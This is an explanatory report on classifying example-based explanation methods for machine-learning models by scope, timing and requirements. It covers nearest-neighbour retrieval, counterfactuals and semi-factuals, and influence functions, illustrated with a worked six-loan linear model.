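# Classifying example-based explanation methods by scope, timing and requirements

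## What an example-based explanation is and the three ways of classifying one

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing a person data, such as a past case, an image from the training set, or part of one. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make such models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Some other XAI methods score each feature of an input by its contribution to the output, while others extract if-then rules or fit a simpler model in place of the complicated one. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines example-based methods by their format, in which the explanation is a data point or part of one, such as a crop of an image. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial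 Intelligence* (2025) lists "record-based", "instance-based" and "case-based" as other names for these methods.

People justified judgements with examples long before AI models existed. Property appraisers defend a valuation by pointing to similar houses with known prices, and *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to AI. The paper uses the term "principle of similarity" for the underlying reasoning, which is that one expects nearly the same prediction for two inputs with nearly the same attributes. Common-law lawyers argue from precedent in a similar way. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), they cite cases that resemble the present one, including both those that ended the same way and those that ended differently.

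The inference can fail in two ways. First, the example may differ too much from the case at hand, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it then cannot faithfully represent how the model would decide. Second, the example and the case may be alike in a way that the model does not use. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer may conclude that colour made them similar when the model used shape.

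### Six loans and one applicant

A very small model makes it possible to check claims of this kind by hand. Take six past loans, A to F. Each has one feature, x, which might stand for the applicant's finances on some standard scale, and a recorded outcome, +1 for a loan that went well and −1 for one that went badly. The model multiplies x by a single learned number, θ, to get a score, and approves the application when the score is positive. Training consists of choosing θ by least squares, which means making the sum of (outcome − θx)² over the six loans as small as possible. The minimum lies at

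θ = Σ(x × outcome) / Σx² = 10/28 ≈ 0.357.

| Case | x | Recorded outcome | Model's score | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | −1.07 | refuse |
| B | −2 | −1 | −0.71 | refuse |
| C | −1 | +1 | −0.36 | refuse |
| D | 1 | +1 | 0.36 | approve |
| E | 2 | +1 | 0.71 | approve |
| F | 3 | +1 | 1.07 | approve |

The query (the input whose prediction needs explaining) is a new applicant with x = 1.2. The score is 0.43, so the model approves the applicant.

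Case C is an exception because the model refuses it even though its recorded outcome is +1. A model with only one parameter can't avoid this, since any θ that approves C would have to be negative and would then refuse D, E and F. Anyone who shows C to the applicant has to be clear about whether it illustrates the recorded outcome or the model's decision.

### The kinds of example

The simplest example to show is a similar case, also called a factual. For the new applicant, the most similar case is D, at a distance of 0.2, followed by E, at 0.8. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, defines similar examples by their features alone, whatever the model predicts for them. Averaging the scores of D and E, each weighted by the inverse of its distance, gives 0.43, exactly the applicant's own score. This works because the model is linear and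 the applicant falls between the two neighbours. Zhang and colleagues developed their method for nonlinear models, where a plain average of neighbours can be some way from the model's score.

Contrasting cases show where a decision would change, or how far it would hold. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) explains one loan refusal in several ways. A factual points to an earlier customer with the same profile who was also refused. A counterfactual tells the applicant that a slightly smaller request would have succeeded, and a semi-factual that even a smaller request would have failed. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives an example with specific amounts. An applicant refused $70,000 might learn that $68,000 would have been approved, which suggests something to do next. Or the applicant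 might learn that even $10,000 would have been refused, which suggests that the amount was not the main problem.

In the loan data, D can also serve as a semi-factual, because the model still approves with x as low as 1. The choice of counterfactual depends on the definition. Poché and colleagues require a case for which the model makes a different prediction, and the nearest of those is C. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training case whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction for the query, which is B. An applicant who was shown C as the typical near miss would have reason to be puzzled on learning that C's loan had gone well.

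Similar and contrasting cases describe the trained model, whereas an influential instance is a training case that helped shape it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if the model had never been trained on a given point. With only six loans, we can find out by refitting the model without each one. Without C, θ rises to 11/27, about 0.407, and the applicant's score goes from 0.43 to 0.49. No other removal moves the score by as much as 0.03. C, which lies on the far side of the decision boundary and was lowering the score, therefore has the most influence on this approval. D, the nearest neighbour, has about half as much. Koh and Liang explain more generally that influence, unlike nearness, gives extra weight to points that the model fits badly. Influence is also weaker than the word may suggest, because no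 single removal here would turn the approval into a refusal.

A prototype is a case that represents its group well. B and E, the middle cases of the low and high groups, are reasonable prototypes for refusals and approvals. A criticism is a case that the chosen prototypes represent badly. C is the obvious candidate because it is next to B but has the same outcome as E. Definitions of a prototype differ somewhat, and Jin and colleagues define the typical example as the one for which the model gives the target prediction the highest probability, which would favour F over E.

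Concepts are more abstract. A concept is a property that many inputs share and that the model represents internally, such as stripes in an image classifier. Poché and colleagues suggest trunk, branch and leaf as possible concepts for trees. When nobody has labelled a concept, the easiest way to convey it is to show a few examples or crops that have it, and the viewer must work out what they have in common. In lending, "stable income" might be a concept, shown through the files of several applicants who have one.

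### Real cases and invented ones

The example does not have to be an existing data point. A program can alter the query until the prediction changes, or use a generative network to create a new image. Molnar's *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a section of a widely used textbook, puts existing and newly created data points under one heading. Poché and colleagues separate them and survey only "natural" examples, those drawn from the training data. One reason they give is that natural examples are realistic by definition, whereas generators for images and other high-dimensional data often produce examples that could not occur. The other is that a generator is usually itself a neural network, so one model is used to explain another.

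The drawback of this restriction is that the data may contain no good example. The loan data has no cases between −1 and 1, so the nearest refused case is far from the boundary. Aryal and Keane collected about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals that eight methods produced on seven tabular datasets, and most were generated rather than taken from the data. Real cases also belong to real people, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that showing them can breach privacy. The methods covered below still draw their examples from data, and generated examples appear only for comparison.

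### Scope

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole class or the whole data distribution. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 50 earlier surveys, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) illustrate the difference by contrasting why a model classified a particular image as a car with how it reaches its conclusions in general.

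D is local because it explains something about one applicant. B and E, shown together as the typical refusal and the typical approval, are global because they give a rough idea of the whole model. Influence can be local or global. Removing C changes θ by 14 per cent, and so changes every score the model gives, including the applicant's, by the same percentage. This calculation is local when used to learn about the applicant and global when used to look for odd records in the training data.

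### Timing

Poché and colleagues sort methods into three groups by timing. Post-hoc methods apply to a model that is already trained. Intrinsic methods, as they use the term, must be set up during training but do not change the final model. By-design methods produce a model that is explainable by construction.

Searching the training set for neighbours of a query is post-hoc because it can start years after training, with no preparation. The influence method TracIn is intrinsic in the survey's sense because it uses checkpoints, copies of the model's parameters that must be saved during training. A more recent example, *Traceprop* (2026), stores the gradient that training computes for each example and would otherwise discard. The gradient is roughly the direction in which that example pushes the parameters. Traceprop stores the gradients as they are computed, without changing the model or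 the training algorithm. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, is explainable by design because the patches it displays are part of its calculation. It compares patches of a new image with prototype patches from its training images and computes the class from the similarities.

Many authors use "intrinsic" only for the by-design group. In the textbook's later chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar treats "intrinsically interpretable" as another name for "interpretable by design". Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, likewise places prototype learning among "built-in" methods, which rely on intrinsically interpretable models. From here on, this report uses "intrinsic" more broadly, for any method that requires preparation before or during training. Some intrinsic methods record the training. The others build the explanation into the model and are called "explainable by design".

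### Requirements

The examples above show how methods differ in what they require. Finding D required only the six values of x. Finding C as the nearest refusal also required the model's decisions on the old cases. Measuring C's influence required the recorded outcomes and the ability to retrain the model.

For a large network, retraining once per case takes too much computation. Koh and Liang's method replaces it with a calculation on the trained model that requires gradients, certain products involving second derivatives, and the training data. The method therefore requires white-box access, which means being able to read the model's weights, activations or gradients. Black-box access means only being able to submit inputs and receive outputs. (In Koh and Liang's title, "black-box" describes models whose predictions are hard to explain, even though their method requires white-box access.)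 Schwalbe and Finzel use "portability" for whether a method can work without access to the model's internals.

The two-way split leaves out a lot of detail. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists what an outsider may lack when trying to trace a prediction back to training examples: the type of architecture, detailed settings such as the number of layers, the trained model, permission to query it, the training algorithm, the training data and the computing power. The paper assumes access to the data throughout, because the task of scoring individual training examples largely breaks down without it. Some concept methods also require a set of examples that people have labelled as showing the concept.

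Requirements and timing constrain each other. For example, a method that needs checkpoints cannot be used after training unless the training run saved them.

### Faithfulness

Classifying a method by scope, timing and requirements doesn't show whether its explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model. This may be the worst case, because the judge will act on the explanation.

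Examples are open to this danger because people accept them so easily. D is the applicant's nearest neighbour whatever θ is. If the sign of θ were reversed, so that the model approved exactly the people it used to refuse, a search on x would still return D. From D alone, the applicant can learn about the data but not about the model. The explanation depends on the model only if someone adds the model's decision on D or measures distance in a way that depends on the model, such as between embeddings (the vectors of internal activations by which a network represents its inputs).

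A comparison based on *Methods Overview* shows why timing matters. Suppose a program classifies an image by finding the k most similar training images and returning their most common class. Those k images explain the prediction completely, because the program used only them. Now suppose a neural network makes the prediction and a separate search retrieves the same k images afterwards. The output looks the same to the viewer, but the network did not use those images when making the prediction. Whether they reflect how it made the prediction depends on how well the search captures what the network treats as similar.

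Whether a method is by-design or post-hoc does not establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. They cite attention mechanisms, which researchers once took to be self-explanatory, a view that later work called into doubt. They also expect every explanation simpler than its model to fail on some inputs, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

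Asking users does not settle whether an explanation is faithful either. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 1,150 lay participants in an online drawing game, in which people who saw similar examples felt they understood the AI better. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, because people who could judge faithfulness directly would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

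### The main classes

Most of the scope and timing labels below follow Poché and colleagues' comparison of individual methods, adjusted for the wider sense of "intrinsic". An individual method can differ from the labels given to its class.

| Class | Object shown | Scope | Timing | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Training cases nearest the query | Local | Post-hoc | Training cases; embeddings or other internal values if distance is to reflect a network |
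| Contrasting cases | Training cases with a different prediction, or distant ones with the same prediction | Local | Post-hoc | Training cases and the model's predictions on them |
| Influence from the finished model | Training cases with the largest estimated effect | Local or global | Post-hoc | Weights, gradients and labelled training data |
| Influence from checkpoints | Training cases with the largest estimated effect | Mostly local | Intrinsic (records the training) | Saved checkpoints, gradients and labelled training data |
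| Influence from repeated training | Training cases whose absence changes the result | Local or global | Intrinsic in Poché and colleagues' labelling | Training procedure, labelled training data and computing power for many runs |
| Selected prototypes and criticisms | Representative and badly represented cases | Mostly global | Post-hoc | Data alone to summarise a dataset; predictions or embeddings as well to summarise a model |
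| Prototype-based classifiers | Training cases or patches that the model compares with the query | Local and global | Intrinsic (explainable by design) | Control of the model's design and training; labelled training data |
| Concepts found after training | Examples or crops that share a property | Mostly global | Post-hoc | White-box access and example data; concept labels for some methods |
| Concepts built into the model | Examples or parts that show the concepts the model uses | Local or global | Intrinsic (explainable by design) | Control of the model's design and training; concept labels for some methods |

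## Retrieving similar and contrasting cases after training

To explain a prediction with similar cases, a program represents the query and every training case as a list of numbers, measures the distance from the query to each case, and displays the closest cases. Most of the research concerns the representation and the distance measure, because these determine whether the retrieved cases reveal anything about the model or only about its data.

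The procedure comes from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a past one. Poché and colleagues describe its usual cycle as retrieving a past case, reusing its solution, revising the solution where it doesn't fit, and retaining the result. An explanation method uses only the retrieval step and applies it to another model's prediction. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) used case-based reasoning to support the outputs of systems that users could not inspect.

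Retrieval is local and post-hoc, and it always requires the training cases. With black-box access, a program can compare raw inputs and attach the model's prediction to each case it finds. Comparing embeddings requires white-box access.

### Where to measure the distance

The simplest choice is the Euclidean distance between raw inputs, ‖q − x‖, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the features of the query q and a training case x. The loan data has only one feature, so this is the absolute difference. The calculation doesn't use the model, so D is the applicant's nearest case whatever θ is.

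With more features, a search on raw inputs can also miss the case with the most similar score. Suppose each loan file contains a second number, u, which the model gives a weight of zero. Let u be 3 for D and 0 for both E and the applicant. On raw inputs, D is now about 3.0 away from the applicant and E only 0.8, so the search returns E. But u doesn't affect the scores, so D's is still the closest to the applicant's. If we multiply each feature by the model's weight before measuring distance, D is 0.07 away and E 0.29, and the search returns D again.

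A deep network usually has no single weight per input feature to multiply by. According to Poché and colleagues, Caruana and colleagues suggested in 1999 measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer instead. The distance is then ‖e(q) − e(x)‖, where e is the embedding. Two photographs that differ in almost every pixel can be close together in that layer if the network has computed similar features from them.

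This distance still counts every activation in the embedding equally, whereas the final layer of a typical image classifier computes the score for a class by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products. Some of those weights may be close to zero. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method called COLE-HP that compares the products rather than the activations. Two images are then close if the same activations contributed similar amounts to the class score. The general form is ‖c(q) − c(x)‖, where c lists the contribution of each feature to the prediction.

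COLE-HP is a twin system. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) defines a twin system as a neural network and a case-based reasoner working on the same dataset, where the network makes the predictions and the reasoner uses feature weights from the network to retrieve explanatory cases. Keane and Kenny coined the term, according to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), but the idea is older. The survey *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) covers 90 articles that combined neural networks with case-based reasoning and mentioned explanation. Of these, 34 contained true twins, describing 21 systems, and the earliest dated from 1999. In most of the others, the network supplied features or weights to a nearest-neighbour program that made the predictions.

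Contribution-based distances depend on how well contributions can be measured. Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether the usual attribution methods, which score each feature's part in a prediction, capture what happens inside a deep network. They also describe a version by Nugent and colleagues that requires only black-box access. It generates artificial cases around the query and uses the model's predictions for them to estimate which features matter there, but this takes a lot of computation with many queries or high-dimensional inputs.

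Models other than neural networks can also supply a distance. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each sorting cases into end points called leaves. The share of trees that put two cases in the same leaf is a natural measure of how similarly the forest handles them, and one minus that share is a distance. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) retrieves cases with a refined version of this measure that follows the forest's predictions more closely.

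### Neighbours at every layer

A deep network computes a different representation at each layer, and a search for similar cases can use any of them. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses them all. It records the output of each layer of an ordinarily trained network for every training case. For a new input, it finds the k training cases with the most similar output at each layer and collects their labels. The experiments used k = 75.

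Next, for each class the input might belong to, Papernot and McDaniel count the neighbours with a different label across all layers. A high count means the training data offers little support for that class. For comparison, they compute the same count for 750 or 850 held-out cases, using each one's true class. A candidate class's score is the fraction of held-out cases whose count is at least as large. The method predicts the class with the highest score, which they call the prediction's credibility.

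Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.2 to 99.1 per cent on handwritten digits, from 90.6 to 90.9 per cent on photographs of house numbers, and from 93.4 to 93.6 per cent on traffic signs. But the method was better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier images of letters, the average credibility was 6 per cent, whereas the network's own output probabilities averaged 33 per cent.

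This method is post-hoc in that it can be added to a trained network, but it also replaces the way the network reaches a decision. The neighbours explain the new procedure's predictions because it computes them from the neighbours' labels. If the original network still makes the predictions and the neighbours are only shown alongside them, the neighbours again come from a separate search, and their relevance needs testing.

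### Testing the distances

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) reports such tests on 14 measures of similarity. Nine of these combine a formula (Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or dot product) with a representation (the raw input, the last hidden layer, or all hidden layers joined together). The other five compare gradients of the loss and can also be used to estimate influence. The models were logistic regressions and neural networks, trained on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. The researchers repeated each test ten times, drawing 500 test cases each time.

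Hanawa and colleagues use a model randomisation test to check whether a similarity measure depends on the model. The measure ranks the training cases by similarity to a query, first with the trained model and then with a copy whose weights are random. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means the order is the same, so training made no difference to the explanation. The desired result is a correlation near 0, and they treat passing this test as a minimum condition for faithfulness.

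Two further tests concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the top-ranked case must have the class that the model predicted for the query, because a dog would be an odd explanation for a prediction of "cat". For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a model to tell these apart. The top-ranked case must then come from the same original class as the query, such as another cat for a cat, even though the model was trained only to separate the merged classes. The table gives the verdicts and average success rates for ten of the measures.

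| Similarity measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, Euclidean | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Raw inputs, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last hidden layer, dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All hidden layers, Euclidean | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
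| All hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Loss gradients, dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Loss gradients, cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Raw inputs automatically fail the randomisation test, with a correlation of exactly 1.00 on every dataset. How plausible their explanations are depends on the data. For handwritten digits, the nearest image by pixels had the predicted class 93 per cent of the time. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it did so only 26 per cent of the time with a small neural network, compared with 75 per cent when the last hidden layer was used to find the nearest image.

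The "passed" results overstate how much the measures depend on the trained model. On Segment, a table of image measurements, the last hidden layer's rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 with those from a random network. This may be because a network with random weights preserves much of the arrangement of its inputs, so cases that start close together stay close. A measure that depends strongly on the model for one dataset may depend on it much less for another.

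In the subclass test, the last hidden layer did no better than raw inputs. This makes sense if the last layer of a trained model mainly keeps what separates the two merged groups, and little of what distinguishes a cat from a frog in the same group. Joining all the layers restores some of that detail but fails the randomisation test.

The loan data shows why dot products do badly. A dot product grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their alignment. For the applicant it is 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 with D, 2.4 with E and 3.6 with F, so F comes out as the most similar case. F would in fact come first for every approved applicant, and A for every refused one. Hanawa and colleagues found the same pattern with influence functions and gradient dot products, which kept selecting a few training cases with very long gradient vectors, whatever the class of the query. Cosine similarity removes the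 effect of length. (With a single feature it removes too much, and D, E and F tie.)

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the loss gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. Its near-perfect score on the identical class test is partly due to how it is defined, because the gradient for a training case depends on its recorded label, which an embedding distance doesn't use. For logistic regression, they show that the measure is the product of two cosines, one between the inputs and one between the prediction errors. The cosine between the errors can be negative only when the two labels differ. Any other measure could get a perfect score on this test if the program discarded every case whose label didn't match before searching. On the subclass test, where labels don't help in this way, the gradient cosine did only slightly better than the cosine of all hidden layers,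 and on CIFAR10 the hidden layers did better with both neural networks.

It's also not obvious that an explanation should always pass the identical class test. Suppose the model refuses a different applicant, with x = −1.2. The nearest case is C, whose loan went well, so the explanation fails the test. Yet C is still the closest precedent, and its outcome is a reason to look at the refusal again. Hanawa and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make apparent errors. That is a good reason to avoid confusing users, but a system that hides cases like C will also hide some of the model's actual mistakes.

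### Contrasting cases

The same search can return contrasting cases if we add a condition on the prediction. Write f(x) for the model's decision on a case and d for whichever distance we have chosen. The nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) is the closest training case that gets a different decision, and Poché and colleagues treat it as the natural form of a counterfactual:

NUN(q) = the training case x with f(x) ≠ f(q) that makes d(q, x) smallest.

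Their general formula for a semi-factual reverses both parts:

SF(q) = the training case x with f(x) = f(q) that makes d(q, x) largest.

For the applicant with x = 1.2, the first formula returns C, at a distance of 2.2. If it uses recorded outcomes instead of the model's decisions, it returns B, at a distance of 3.2. C is the better guide to the model because the model's decisions switch somewhere between C and D, and B makes the boundary look farther away than it is.

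The second formula gives a worse result. Of the approved cases D, E and F, it selects F, the farthest from the applicant. The applicant lies between F and the model's decision boundary at x = 0, so a loan to someone with x = 3 is no argument for lending to someone with x = 1.2. Yampolsky and colleagues use this farthest-case rule for their random forests, so their method has the same problem.

Researchers began looking for semi-factuals because they wanted stronger arguments than the nearest neighbour could provide. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, note that supplying only the nearest case has shortcomings and that cases should be chosen for their usefulness in an explanation. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, illustrate this with Mary, who was refused a loan. Her nearest neighbour is Belinda, who has the same profile and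 was also refused. Sally was refused despite a much higher credit score, so her case supports Mary's refusal more strongly. For an approval, the useful precedent is an applicant with weaker finances who was still approved (D in the loan data).

Several rules find such cases by taking account of the boundary. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, trace the history of these rules. An early one, by Doyle and colleagues, relied on hand-written scores for how convincing a difference in each feature would be, and the researchers had to rewrite the scores halfway through one of their user tests. Cummins and Bridge's method, KLEOR (2006), avoids this work. In its simplest version, it finds the nearest unlike neighbour and then returns the case closest to *that*, among the cases in the query's own class:

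SF(q) = the training case x with f(x) = f(q) that makes d(x, NUN(q)) smallest.

From C, the distances to D, E and F are 2, 3 and 4, so the method returns D. Starting from B gives the same answer. A second version also requires the semi-factual to be closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is, and a third applies this condition feature by feature. In 2009, Nugent and colleagues instead fitted a simple logistic regression to the cases around the query and picked the same-class neighbour with the most marginal probability, which would also be D.

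With so few loans, D is both the nearest neighbour and the best semi-factual. If another approved case existed at x = 0.1, D would remain the nearest neighbour, but the new case would become the best semi-factual and support a much stronger statement about how far the approval holds.

A pair of contrasting cases can still mislead. Poché and colleagues report Cummins and Bridge's warning that the line between a semi-factual and a counterfactual may cross the decision boundary more than once. The loan model has only one boundary point, so it approves everything between D and 0 and refuses everything between C and 0. A deep network could refuse some cases that lie between two approved ones, and neither approved case would reveal this.

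Comparisons of these methods depend heavily on what counts as a good semi-factual. In their 2023 benchmark, Aryal and Keane ran five methods on seven tabular datasets. One was a new "most distant neighbour" rule, which looks for a same-class case that shares many features with the query but differs as much as possible on one. It found the farthest cases on four of the datasets, while the KLEOR methods found cases closer to the nearest unlike neighbour. In the loan data, F is farther from the query and D is closer to the boundary, and averaging the two measures would not settle which one a lender should show. On three datasets, every case the new rule returned differed from its query in more than three features, which makes for a clumsy "even if" sentence.

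The 2024 comparison by Aryal and Keane extended this to eight methods and five measures. An improved version of the most distant neighbour rule had the best average rank, but no method did well on most of the measures, and starting from a counterfactual gave no consistent advantage. Methods that select real cases produced more plausible semi-factuals than those that generate new ones, but plausibility was measured as closeness to the training data, which favours real cases. KLEOR had the lowest robustness score on six of the seven datasets, meaning that a small change to the query could produce a very different explanation. Such jumps are hard to avoid when a method has to choose among a limited number of real cases.

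### Sparse data, search cost and misread similarity

A search always returns a case, even if nothing in the data is close. An applicant with x = 0.1 would get a score of about 0.036, barely enough for approval. The nearest case is D, whose score is ten times as high, and anyone shown only D would think the decision much safer than it was. Gaps in the data affect the unlike neighbour more because it has to be close and also get a different decision. With many features, the nearest such case may differ from the query in most of them, and the explanation then no longer identifies which difference matters. Showing the distance, or the model's score for each retrieved case, would at least make a poor match visible.

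Computation is a smaller problem. Comparing the query with every training case is slow for a large dataset, and searching all layers multiplies the work. Papernot and McDaniel, whose networks have early layers that each produce tens of thousands of numbers per image, use locality-sensitive hashing. This gives similar vectors the same short code with high probability, so the program compares the query only with cases that share its code. Developers also have to recompute the stored embeddings whenever they retrain the model.

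The hardest problem is that a retrieved case comes without a reason for its selection. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that users are unlikely to accept a similar case if they can't understand why it counts as similar, and that a degree of similarity is also difficult to interpret. A loan applicant, for example, can't interpret a distance of 0.07 between two lists of contributions. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* presents a method for people who don't know the classes well enough to judge a match. It selects neighbours that are representative of their class and that non-experts can interpret, rather than simply the closest ones. This may well make the examples clearer, though a typical member of the class can be less informative about an unusual query.

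Users may also accept the case but supply the wrong reason, as with the red, round objects in the earlier example. Papernot and McDaniel found a more serious example of this ambiguity in a well-known image classifier that labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented the error as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images from the basketball class. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, but the images also resembled the query in other ways, including a ball of similar colour in the air, white clothing and the position of the players' arms.

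The neighbours alone could not distinguish between these explanations, so Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out of the picture. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class were all of white tennis players on green backgrounds like the one behind Obama. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the original label, but allowed that skin colour might have too. The evidence for the ball came mainly from rerunning the model on a changed input.

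## Estimating the influence of training examples from the finished model

The football example involved changing the query and running the model again. Influence methods instead estimate the effect of changing the training data, so they can pick out training examples that look nothing like the query.

### Leave-one-out influence

The most direct definition is leave-one-out influence, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace back to Cook and Weisberg's work on regression. Train the model on all the data, train it again without case i, and compare the two models on the query q:

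LOO(i, q) = g(q, θ₋ᵢ) − g(q, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters learned from all the data, θ₋ᵢ for those learned without case i, and g for the output we want to explain. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the loss on the query for g, which requires a label for the query. The new loan applicant has no recorded outcome yet, so the table below uses the score instead.

| Case removed | Refitted θ | Change in the applicant's score | First-order estimate of the change |
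|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.368 | +0.014 | +0.009 |
| B | 0.333 | −0.029 | −0.024 |
| C | 0.407 | +0.060 | +0.058 |
| D | 0.333 | −0.029 | −0.028 |
| E | 0.333 | −0.029 | −0.024 |
| F | 0.368 | +0.014 | +0.009 |

(The next part explains the last column.) C again has the largest effect, ahead of D, the nearest case. D is usually called a proponent of the approval because removing it lowers the score, and C an opponent because removing it raises the score.

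F is a less obvious opponent. Its loan went well and the model approves it, yet the applicant's score rises without F. The model gives F a score of 1.07, which is above its outcome of 1, so F was pulling θ down slightly. Koh and Liang found a similar surprise in an image classifier that separated dogs from fish, where some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs.

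Measuring leave-one-out influence for all n cases requires n + 1 trained models. With neural networks, two training runs on the same data can also give different predictions if they start from different random parameters or take the cases in a different order. The difference measured from one refit per case therefore includes this random variation as well as the effect of removing the case. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that reducing this error to σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs for each case, so making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many runs.

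### The influence function

Koh and Liang avoid retraining by calculating how the parameters would change if a training case counted for slightly more or less. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training cases. If case z gets an extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on one case. Each case starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

At the new minimum, θ′, the slope of the weighted loss is zero:

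∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′) = 0

If the parameters have moved only a short distance, Δ = θ′ − θ, then the slope of R at the new point is approximately ∇R(θ) + HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first term is zero because θ was already a minimum. Dropping the very small terms that multiply ε by Δ leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

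Setting ε = −1/n gives the change in the parameters from removing z. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's output turns this into a change in the prediction:

change in g(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇g(q, θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

(Koh and Liang define influence by adding weight to a case rather than removing it, which reverses the sign.)

For the loan model, the gradient of the applicant's score is x = 1.2. The gradient of the loss on C is −2 × x × (outcome − θx) = −2 × (−1) × 1.357 = 2.714. The Hessian times n is 2Σx² = 56. The estimate is 1.2 × 2.714 / 56 = 0.058, close to the true change of 0.060. It is slightly low because removing C also removes C's share of the curvature, so an exact calculation divides by 54 rather than 56. A and F account for much more of the curvature, and their estimates are too small by about a third. In a dataset of thousands, a single case's share would usually be too small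 to matter.

In the formula, the training gradient gives extra weight to badly fitted cases, such as C, whose error is 1.36 against 0.64 for D. The query gradient shows which parameters this prediction depends on, and the inverse Hessian measures how weakly the rest of the data constrains them. If we duplicated all six loans, θ would stay the same, but the total curvature would double and the estimated effect of removing one copy of C would fall to 0.029. In Koh and Liang's model for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian makes every training 7 appear to help the model recognise a new 7, although some actually make it harder.

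The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has converged. Strict convexity ensures that the Hessian has an inverse and that the new minimum is the one retraining would find. Without convergence, ∇R(θ) isn't zero. Linear and logistic regression can satisfy both conditions, but deep networks usually satisfy neither, because their losses have many low points and developers often stop training early. A common fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is large enough to make the inverse exist.

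The other difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. For each query, Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹∇g(q, θ) without writing out the Hessian, using only its products with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then take the dot product of this approximation with every training gradient.

### Gradient similarity and representer points

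A method that requires less computation leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients directly, by their dot product (Grad-Dot) or their cosine (Grad-Cos). Hanawa and colleagues tested both. The method needs no assumption about curvature. With one parameter, the Hessian only rescales the scores, so Grad-Dot ranks the six loans exactly as the influence function does. With many parameters, the rankings can differ. For example, if only two of a thousand loan files mentioned a guarantor, removing one could greatly change the weight on that feature, but Grad-Dot would not take this into account.

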